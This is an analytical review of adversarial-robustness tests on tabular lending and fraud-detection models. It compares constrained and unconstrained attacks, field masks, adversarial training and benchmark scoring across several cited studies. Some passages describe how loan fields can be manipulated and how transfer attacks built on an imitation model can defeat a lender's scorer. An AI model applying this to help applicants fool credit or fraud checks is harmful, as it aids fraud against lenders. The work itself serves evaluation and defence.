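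The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any column, so a gradient attack changes every column that helps even slightly. On LCLD, the projection step recalculates the instalment but repairs nothing else. If the attack also raises the number of open accounts above the total number of accounts, the record becomes invalid, even if the changes to income and loan amount would have been enough for the attack to succeed. The mask freezes the credit-bureau fields, so both account counts keep their original, consistent values.

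The attack without a mask could also have produced every record that the masked attack produced. Valid changes could therefore flip at least 2,832 loans in both tests, and the test with projection alone missed at least 761 of them. An attack that handles only some of the rules during its search can still understate fragility.

### When the constraints remove most of the damage

On IEEE-CIS, repairing the categorical fields raised PR-AUC only from 0.075, the figure without any rules, to 0.079, and 93.7 flips were valid. Adding the mask raised PR-AUC to 0.412, close to the clean 0.433, and left 4.3 valid flips. Measured by the loss of PR-AUC, the unconstrained attack overstated the damage by a factor of about 17. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to how much the mutable and predictive features overlap. The fraud model relies mostly on fields that a cardholder or thief doesn't control, while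 the loan model relies on fields that a borrower does control.

They describe this mask as conservative, and outsiders can't tell what many of the dataset's 392 features mean. If a frozen field is a running total of the customer's past purchases, an attacker with time to prepare could change it by buying more. The factor of 17 is therefore probably too high for such an attacker.

On Sparkov, by contrast, most of the recovery comes from projection, before any mask is applied. The dataset's 11 original fields become 75 columns, largely through one-hot encoding of categories like state and purchase type. An unconstrained attack can make a purchase nine-tenths groceries and one-tenth travel, and such mixtures evidently affect the model's output. With a budget of 0.1, the original category can fall only to 0.9 and no other can rise above 0.1, so projection, which keeps the largest value, always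 restores the original category.

This removes impossible mixtures, but it also rules out a complete switch from one category to another, which is often the easiest change for a fraudster to make. Part of Sparkov's recovery from 0.005 to 0.440 corrects overstated fragility, but part may arise because the small budget excludes realistic attacks. A test that allowed complete switches, each using a realistic share of the budget, would separate the two effects.

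CCFD serves as a control because it has no rules to break, so filtering changes nothing. PR-AUC fell from 0.683 to 0.598 even though no decisions flipped. The results varied widely between runs, as expected with only about ten frauds in the test set.

### The same lender with and without a mask

Niewzwaag and colleagues, writing in September 2026, attacked three models of Lending Club loans while changing only the fields they judged an applicant could manipulate. They had earlier run unconstrained attacks to choose a budget. At 0.1, the ROC AUC figures are:

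| Model | Fields attacked | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Manipulable | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.862 |
| Neural network | Manipulable | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| Transformer | Manipulable | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Not named | All | not given | 0.78 | 0.74 |

If the unnamed model also started at about 0.90, it lost 0.12 to 0.16 under the unconstrained attacks, while the three named models lost 0.03 to 0.04 under the masked attacks. The masked loss would then be about a fifth to a third of the unconstrained loss. Random corruption of field values shows a similar gap, with an ROC AUC of 0.74 when every field could be corrupted and about 0.86 when some could not.

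The last row doesn't name its model, which makes the comparison less clean. The neural network is the most likely candidate, because Niewzwaag and colleagues call it their baseline and mention its clean score just before the unconstrained tests. The three named models have almost identical clean scores, so assuming the wrong one would barely change that figure. But models with similar clean scores can differ greatly under attack, so the scores under attack may still not be comparable.

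With a budget of 0.02, unconstrained FGSM and PGD lowered the ROC AUC to 0.86, about the same level as the masked attacks did with a budget of 0.1. On this evidence, restricting the attacker to the manipulable fields protected the model about as much as cutting the budget from 0.1 to 0.02. With a budget of 0.4, unconstrained PGD lowered the ROC AUC to 0.07, an almost complete reversal of the ranking. The team didn't run the masked attacks at that budget, so the gap between masked and unconstrained attacks there is unknown.

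A lender that looked only at ROC AUC would underestimate these attacks, because a fall of 0.04 can accompany a larger effect on decisions. The masked FGSM attack reduced the share of defaulters that logistic regression caught from 75.8 to 65.0 per cent, so the model missed about one in seven of the defaulters it would otherwise have caught. DeepFool, which aims just past the boundary, reduced the transformer's share from 75.9 to 50.5 per cent in the main results, or to about 60 per cent in the appendix's averages. It changed the ranking much less, because a defaulter who barely crosses the cut-off still ranks below most good borrowers.

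The possible leakage in this extract may also help explain why the masked attacks had only mild effects. If the leaked information is in a column that those attacks freeze, such as one of the categorical ones, an applicant's lies would hardly affect the score. Models built on cleaner data would have to rely more on fields like income, and the mask would protect them less.

### How much room valid attacks leave

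Simonetto and colleagues' results on LCLD limit how much unconstrained attacks could overstate fragility there, although they didn't compare constrained and unconstrained attacks directly. They attacked only loans that had gone bad, under the LCLD rules described earlier and with an L2 budget of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of these loans that five neural networks still classified as bad under the older C-PGD, under CAPGD and under Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which adds a genetic search.

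| Network | Clean | C-PGD | CAPGD without repair | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 38.3 | 27.1 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 5.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 17.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 30.4 | 6.3 | 0.4 |

Valid attacks reduced RLN's accuracy to 0.0 per cent, so an unconstrained attack could not lower it further. An unconstrained attack could lower the accuracy of TabTransformer, VIME and TabNet by at most another 7.9, 2.4 and 0.4 percentage points. A large gap between valid and unconstrained attacks is possible only for STG, which still recognised 53.6 per cent of the bad loans under valid attacks.

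The C-PGD results would have supported the opposite conclusion. C-PGD also produces only valid successes, but it did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks. A researcher who compared it with an effective unconstrained attack would have reported that the constraints remove practically all the danger, but only because C-PGD's search had failed. A single component can account for much of the difference between attacks. Removing the repair step from CAPGD raised TabNet's measured accuracy from 6.3 to 30.4 per cent.

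Most of these networks also remain vulnerable to attacks with a smaller budget. With half the budget, CAA still reduced RLN to 0.0 per cent and TabNet to 0.7 per cent, though TabTransformer recovered to 23.8 per cent and VIME to 17.0 per cent.

Newer kinds of model are no safer on this data. Tabular foundation models learn in advance from many synthetic tables. To score a loan, they read a set of labelled examples, called the context, instead of being trained on the lender's records. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports tests of two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with 10,000 LCLD loans as context, alongside ordinary tree models. The figures are again percentages of bad loans recognised. For the last column, the researchers made the altered applications by attacking a different model, VIME, and then submitted them to the others.

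| Model | Clean | Attacked directly with CAA | Given attacks made on VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 6.5 |

Boosted trees did almost as badly as the foundation models, so the collapse under valid attacks is not a peculiarity of neural networks.

The random forest row shows that a failed search for attacks is poor evidence of robustness. The forest still correctly classified 27.5 per cent of the bad loans when attacked directly, but only 6.5 per cent when given applications designed to defeat a different model under the same budget. Valid attacks therefore existed for most of the loans that the direct search failed on. It missed them because it had no gradient to follow and relied on the genetic algorithm. The last column also weakens the objection that such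 attacks require inside knowledge of the lender's model. An attacker who trains an imitation on similar loans could do nearly as well on three of these models and better on the fourth, although few individual applicants would have the skill.

### What explains the split

Unconstrained attacks overstate the damage several times over in the masked tests on Lending Club loans and by much more on IEEE-CIS, but hardly at all on most of the LCLD networks. Several differences between the studies contribute to this variation. The largest is probably how far the mutable features overlap with the predictive ones, which is also how Model A and Model B differ. In a linear model under the L-infinity norm, the share of the attacker's power that remains under a mask is the sum of the absolute weights on mutable features divided by the sum on all features. This is 0.7/1.9, or 37 per cent, for Model A and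 100 per cent for Model B. A lender can calculate this share for its own scorecard in minutes, before running any attack.

Overlap depends on both the model and which fields the researcher treats as mutable. The FraudBench mask allows changes to the loan amount, which Niewzwaag and colleagues hold fixed. Different assumptions about what a borrower can change therefore explain some of the contrast between a mild effect in one study and a collapse in the other.

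Both studies set a budget of 0.1, but in different units. In FraudBench it means a tenth of a standard deviation, while Niewzwaag and colleagues mean a tenth of a field's range after removing outliers. For credit utilisation, a tenth of a standard deviation is 2.4 percentage points, and a tenth of the range would be about 10 points if the outlier filter cut utilisation off near 100 per cent. The study with the larger changes thus found the smaller effect, so budget alone is unlikely to explain the contrast. This again suggests that overlap, and perhaps leakage, contributed to it.

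The model's performance before any attack may matter too. The FraudBench loan model has a clean PR-AUC of 0.308, compared with 0.20 for guessing. A model that separates good and bad loans so weakly tends to give many of them similar scores, so small changes, feasible or not, can move a loan past many others in the ranking. The constrained and unconstrained distances are then both short, and a budget of 0.1 may exceed both.

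Differences in attack strength have confused this debate since before FraudBench. Sheatsley (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, found that up to 82 per cent of the adversarial examples from leading attacks broke rules learned from network and phishing data, and that enforcing the rules raised model accuracy by up to 34 per cent. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), attacks built to obey such rules still caused misclassification more than 95 per cent of the time, and an attacker who controlled only five randomly chosen features succeeded about half the time. Neither study covers lending, but together they fit the pattern on LCLD, where rules stop attacks that ignore them but do much less against attacks designed to obey them.

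Saving running time is a poor reason to rely on a filter. In November 2026, Silva and colleagues ran constrained and unconstrained versions of the same attacks on network data, and the step that enforces the data's structure added little to the running time.

Even the most careful of these results is limited by its rules, because a flip counts as valid if it passes the rules that somebody wrote down. The rules that Zeng and colleagues list for LCLD require a proper one-hot code for the loan's term but not for its purpose, which the paper also names as a field that borrowers can change. With a budget of 0.1, an attack can't switch the purpose completely, but it can move it a tenth of the way to another purpose, and the checker as described would accept the result. The listed rules also don't require the debt-to-income ratio to be consistent with income. Some of the 2,832 valid flips may therefore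 be records that no application could produce.

Leaving out a rule can also weaken the attack. For example, if a test holds the debt-to-income ratio fixed, the attacker can't lower it by reporting an inflated income. Rerunning the LCLD test with a one-hot rule for loan purpose and with the ratio recalculated from income would show which effect is larger, and would require only two more repairs in the projection step.

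## Whether the measure changes which model or defence looks best

A lender choosing between models could use a measure that exaggerates fragility, as long as it exaggerates equally for all of them, because the ranking would still be right. Holding past delinquencies fixed reversed the ranking of Model A and Model B, but those models were invented. Researchers have also compared rankings of trained models and defences, though several of these comparisons test something narrower than they seem to.

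### Model rankings in TabularBench

The largest comparison is TabularBench, a 2024 benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues. It covers Lending Club loans (LCLD), phishing links, botnet traffic, malware and survival in intensive care. For each dataset, it has 70 neural networks, one for each combination of five designs, two kinds of training (ordinary or adversarial) and seven choices of training data (real data alone, or real data plus synthetic records from one of six methods).

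The designs differ mainly in how they treat the columns. TabTransformer relates the categorical fields to one another, and TabNet selects which features to use at each of several steps. STG learns gates that can switch features off, RLN penalises each weight separately and so keeps few connections, and VIME first learns to fill in hidden values. On LCLD, with ordinary training and no synthetic records, they recognised these percentages of bad loans:

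| Network | No attack | Unconstrained attack, invalid results counted as failures | Constrained attack (CAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 0.4 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 53.6 |

STG ranks last without an attack but first, by a wide margin, under a constrained attack. A lender who chose the most accurate network without an attack would pick TabTransformer, which misses more than nine in ten bad loans under the constrained attack. STG may do better because its gates switched off fields that an applicant can change, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

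Simonetto and colleagues conclude that, under ordinary training, robustness to unconstrained attacks is unrelated to robustness to constrained ones. On LCLD, the correlation between the two is 0.15, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

The table suggests a narrower reading of the 0.15, as a correlation between constrained robustness and ordinary accuracy. The benchmark restores the original record whenever an attack produces an invalid one, which is post-hoc filtering again, and on LCLD the unconstrained attack produced almost nothing valid. Accuracy under that attack is therefore within 0.1 percentage points of ordinary accuracy for all 70 networks, and the appendix lists the same correlation with constrained robustness for both. Neither ordinary accuracy nor a filtered test would have picked out STG.

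On this dataset, counting every flip, valid or not, might still have identified the right network. Valid attacks alone leave the other four networks with at most 7.9 per cent accuracy, and a strong enough unconstrained attack would do at least as much damage. STG would still come first unless its own accuracy fell below theirs.

The phishing data give a better test, because the unconstrained attack produced some valid records there. RLN and TabTransformer looked safest under that attack, with 90.1 and 82.5 per cent accuracy, but it had mostly failed to produce valid records against them. Under the constrained attack, their accuracy fell to 10.8 and 8.9 per cent, the two lowest scores, while STG's fell only from 59.6 to 58.0 per cent.

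"No relation" is also too strong for some of the benchmark's other data. In the intensive-care data, the correlation under ordinary training is 0.62 (p = 0.00025). After adversarial training, it rises to 0.91 in that data and to 0.76 on LCLD. Part of that rise is nearly automatic, because once training has made both attacks ineffective, accuracy under either one stays close to accuracy without an attack. When adversarial training uses synthetic data, Simonetto and colleagues see a linear relationship only for STG, TabTransformer and VIME.

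Robust accuracy can also mislead because the benchmark attacks only bad loans. One adversarially trained TabNet scores 100 per cent on LCLD by rejecting every applicant. Among the networks that do distinguish between loans, the highest score is 81.2 per cent, for an STG network trained on attacked and synthetic records. The published precision and recall imply that this network also rejects about 58 per cent of the borrowers who repaid, compared with 36 per cent for the ordinary STG network, so some of its apparent robustness comes from rejecting more applicants. A fairer ranking would first set each network's cut-off so that all of them reject the same share of borrowers who repaid.

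### Model rankings in FraudBench

FraudBench, from Zeng and colleagues, adds boosted trees (XGBoost) and compares them with a neural network and with an ensemble that averages the predictions of both and a logistic regression. To treat all three alike, the team used Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs the model's scores but no gradient. The table gives PR-AUC on LCLD and on the online transactions in IEEE-CIS:

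| Model | LCLD, unconstrained | LCLD, filtered | IEEE-CIS, unconstrained | IEEE-CIS, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.121 | 0.305 | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| XGBoost | 0.179 | 0.360 | 0.037 | 0.548 |
| Ensemble | 0.139 | 0.367 | 0.063 | 0.516 |

On LCLD, filtering puts the ensemble first instead of XGBoost. On IEEE-CIS, it reverses the ranking of all three models. On the simulated card data, XGBoost stays first and the other two swap places. The ranking does not change on the anonymised card data, which have no rules to break.

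These reversals are real, but the filtered scores are again close to the clean ones (0.305 against 0.308 for the neural network on LCLD). The comparison is therefore largely between models under attack and models left alone, and those rankings could differ even if every change were feasible. XGBoost also does better than the ensemble on LCLD by number of flipped decisions, although the filtered scores rank the ensemble first. Square Attack flipped about 290 of XGBoost's decisions and about 2,840 of the ensemble's. Differences in where each model's cut-off falls could explain some of that gap.

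A lender would want to know which model best withstands an applicant who obeys the rules, but Square Attack ran only without rules or with a filter afterwards. In FraudBench's defence tests, with in-attack projection and a mask on immutable fields, the undefended neural network kept a PR-AUC of 0.412 on IEEE-CIS and the ensemble only 0.030, although the filtered ranking had put the ensemble ahead. The ensemble's figure is hard to interpret, because it is lower than the 0.063 under Square Attack with no rules, and the benchmark's main attack needs gradients that boosted trees don't have. Running MoEvA2, the genetic search, against all three models would give a clearer answer, but Zeng and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

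### Whether cheap examples are good enough for training

A measure that is poor for judging models can still be useful for improving them. Adversarial training needs many attacked records, and unconstrained ones are quick to make. If training on them protects a model against valid attacks, a lender could harden the model without first writing down every constraint on the data.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, say that unconstrained examples are "sufficient". They trained three networks on examples that ignored the data rules, with a small budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. They then attacked the networks with an early version of CAA. On LCLD, the percentage of bad loans recognised under attack changed as follows:

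| Network | Ordinary training | Training on unconstrained examples |
|---|---|---|
| RLN | 0.1 | 66.1 |
| TabTransformer | 13.5 | 70.8 |
| VIME | 6.6 | 14.7 |

The gains for RLN and TabTransformer are large and hold against valid attacks, which is good evidence that easily generated examples can help. The results do not show that such examples are "sufficient", because VIME still missed about 85 per cent of bad loans, and the three trained networks reached only 56 to 70 per cent on the phishing data. The team also trained no network on valid examples, so we cannot tell whether those would have worked better.

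Simonetto and colleagues cite earlier work led by Salijona Dyrmishi on text, malware and botnet detection. By their account, that work found that building attacks as working objects, such as malware that still runs, takes a lot of resources, and it proposed changing the model's inputs under constraints as a less demanding way to assess robustness. This supports using constrained examples in place of real malware, but not dropping the constraints.

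TabularBench shows how uneven adversarial training can be on LCLD, again without synthetic records:

| Network | No attack, after training | CAA, before training | CAA, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 73.9 | 7.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 69.5 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 65.5 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| STG | 15.6 | 53.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The paper reports that adversarial training improves accuracy under attack in all cases, but its own figures for STG and TabNet contradict this. After training, STG recognised only 15.6 per cent of bad loans even without an attack, and TabNet approved every applicant. A lender who chose STG for its robustness and then added this defence would have made it miss most bad loans.

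RLN, by contrast, improves without becoming much stricter, rejecting about 39 per cent of good borrowers after training and 37 per cent before. Adding synthetic records from a generator called TVAE raised VIME's accuracy under attack to 66.1 per cent, with a similar share of good borrowers rejected. The ranking of defences therefore depends on the network, the rest of the training method and the type of attacked example.

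### When an attack reveals the label

Niewzwaag and colleagues trained each of their three Lending Club models in six ways, once on clean data and five times on a mixture of 80 per cent clean and 20 per cent attacked records. They then tested every version against every attack. These are the ROC AUC figures for the transformer:

| Training | Clean test | FGSM test | DeepFool test | Random corruption test |
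|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Random corruption | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on FGSM examples appears very successful, since the model ranks borrowers better under attack (0.980) than without one (0.901). The attack, which altered defaulters' records to make them look safer, raised the share of defaulters the model caught from 68.4 to 94.4 per cent.

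An attacker can always submit the original application unchanged, so a model's score under the worst possible attack can't be higher than its clean score. When a measured score is higher, the attack has failed to find the model's weaknesses, and the excess doesn't measure the model's robustness.

The excess probably arose because the attack's changes revealed which records belonged to defaulters. Suppose a test alters only defaulters' records and always shifts the same fields by 0.1. The shift may leave incomes that are unusually high given the rest of the file, or card balances that no longer fit utilisation. A model trained on such records can learn to detect these traces, which appear only in defaulters' records.

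The published results show that the gradient attacks and DeepFool altered only defaulters' records. For all 18 trained models, the share of good borrowers approved is the same on the clean, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool tests. The FGSM-trained transformer predicted about 3,200 more defaults under FGSM than on clean data, and almost all of the increase came from detecting more actual defaulters. Niewzwaag and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the trained models learn to recognise the fixed shift, which makes altered defaulters easier to separate.

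In a linear model such as logistic regression, the same direction raises everyone's approval score, so an FGSM step can only raise the score and the model should catch fewer defaulters. Yet the FGSM-trained regression caught more defaulters under attack (86.8 per cent) than without one (71.0 per cent). Unless the code contains an error, the attack must have used another model's gradient, probably that of the version trained on clean data. The grid would then measure resistance to records designed to fool an older model, which is much easier than resisting an attacker who targets the new one.

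Detecting doctored applications is less useful if good borrowers doctor them too. Garmaise found that borrowers who rounded up their assets fell behind far more often than others, but many of them still kept up their payments. The FGSM, PGD and DeepFool tests include no good borrowers who exaggerated, so they can't show how many of them the trained model would reject.

The random corruption test avoids this problem because it alters good and bad borrowers alike. On this test, FGSM training scored 0.858, slightly below the 0.864 of the model with no defence. The same defence ranks first on the FGSM test and last on the corruption test. Random corruption imitates fraud poorly, so its ranking isn't the right one for fraud either, but the test provides no evidence that FGSM training made the transformer generally harder to disturb.

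Niewzwaag and colleagues interpret the smaller gains from DeepFool training as genuine hardening of the boundary. This is plausible because DeepFool does not apply a fixed shift. But the DeepFool test also altered only defaulters, and the trained transformer again scored slightly higher under attack (0.907) than on clean data (0.903).

FraudBench's best defence result raises the same suspicion. Under projection with a mask, adversarial training lifted the neural network's PR-AUC on LCLD from 0.105 to 0.316, which is higher than the undefended network's clean score of 0.308. Training may have produced a better network, or the network may have learned to read the label from the direction of the attack. It could do so because an attack that uses the label pushes bad loans towards approval and good ones towards rejection. A clean score for the trained network would help to separate these explanations,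 but the defence table in Zeng and colleagues doesn't give one. A better check would be to push every applicant towards approval, whatever the label, since real applicants would all seek approval.

The score on the simulated card data rose from 0.501 to 0.577 but stayed below the clean score of 0.626, so this gain shows no such warning sign. FraudBench also tested a simple input check that clips numeric values to within three standard deviations of the mean. The check left the LCLD score at 0.105, which is unsurprising because the attack moves each field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

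### AURORA's single score

Silva and colleagues designed AURORA partly to keep unrealistic examples from distorting an evaluation. The tool runs several attacks and combines the results into a score out of 100:

score = 100 − (S + M + D)/3

S is the success rate of attacks that aim for a particular decision, M is the share of predictions that change, and D is the percentage fall in accuracy. AURORA discounts S and M when the altered records lie beyond the threshold distance described earlier. The team tried it on one boosted-tree model that detects network intrusions:

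| Attacks used | Average over all attacks | Strongest attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the data rules | 65 | 13 |
| Original, unconstrained versions | 83 | 73 |

The discount corrects the ranking of attacks. HopSkipJump, an unconstrained attack, reached its target decision in every case but with impossible records, so the discount cuts its success rate to 0.14 per cent. A2PM, which respects the specified data rules, keeps its 84.5 per cent success rate and becomes the strongest attack.

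The discount doesn't correct the judgement of the model. The same model scores 13 against good attacks and 73 against bad ones, because AURORA counts an attack's failure to produce realistic records as the model's strength. Filtering has the same flaw. Silva and colleagues warn that the higher scores show how a user could misjudge a model, and that nobody should take them as an absolute evaluation.

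AURORA's formula doesn't discount D for impossible records, so they still lower the score by reducing accuracy. That reduction accounts for nearly all of the 27 points the model loses in the unconstrained worst case. Ineffective attacks also raise the model's average score. One of the methods, ZOO, produced no adversarial examples, and leaving it out would reduce the average from 65 to about 54 and change the model's label from "robust" to "moderately robust".

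The threshold is also hard to justify for lending. Each numeric field contributes its median, which reflects the size of a typical value rather than how far an applicant could change it. The contribution also depends on scaling, because standardised fields often have medians near zero and add almost nothing, while the same fields can add much more under min-max scaling. AURORA calculates the threshold from the records that an attack flipped, so the threshold may differ between competing models. The thresholds that applied in this test ranged only from 4.02 to 4.07, but the test had just one model.

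AURORA's validity checks cover one-hot codes but not relationships between fields, so a loan application with a higher income and an unchanged debt-to-income ratio would count in full if it stayed within the threshold. Silva and colleagues mention rules between features as future work. They have not yet tested whether the score ranks competing models correctly, on lending data or any other data. The score of 13 is the most informative of their four, and the discount did not affect it because A2PM's records stayed well within the threshold.
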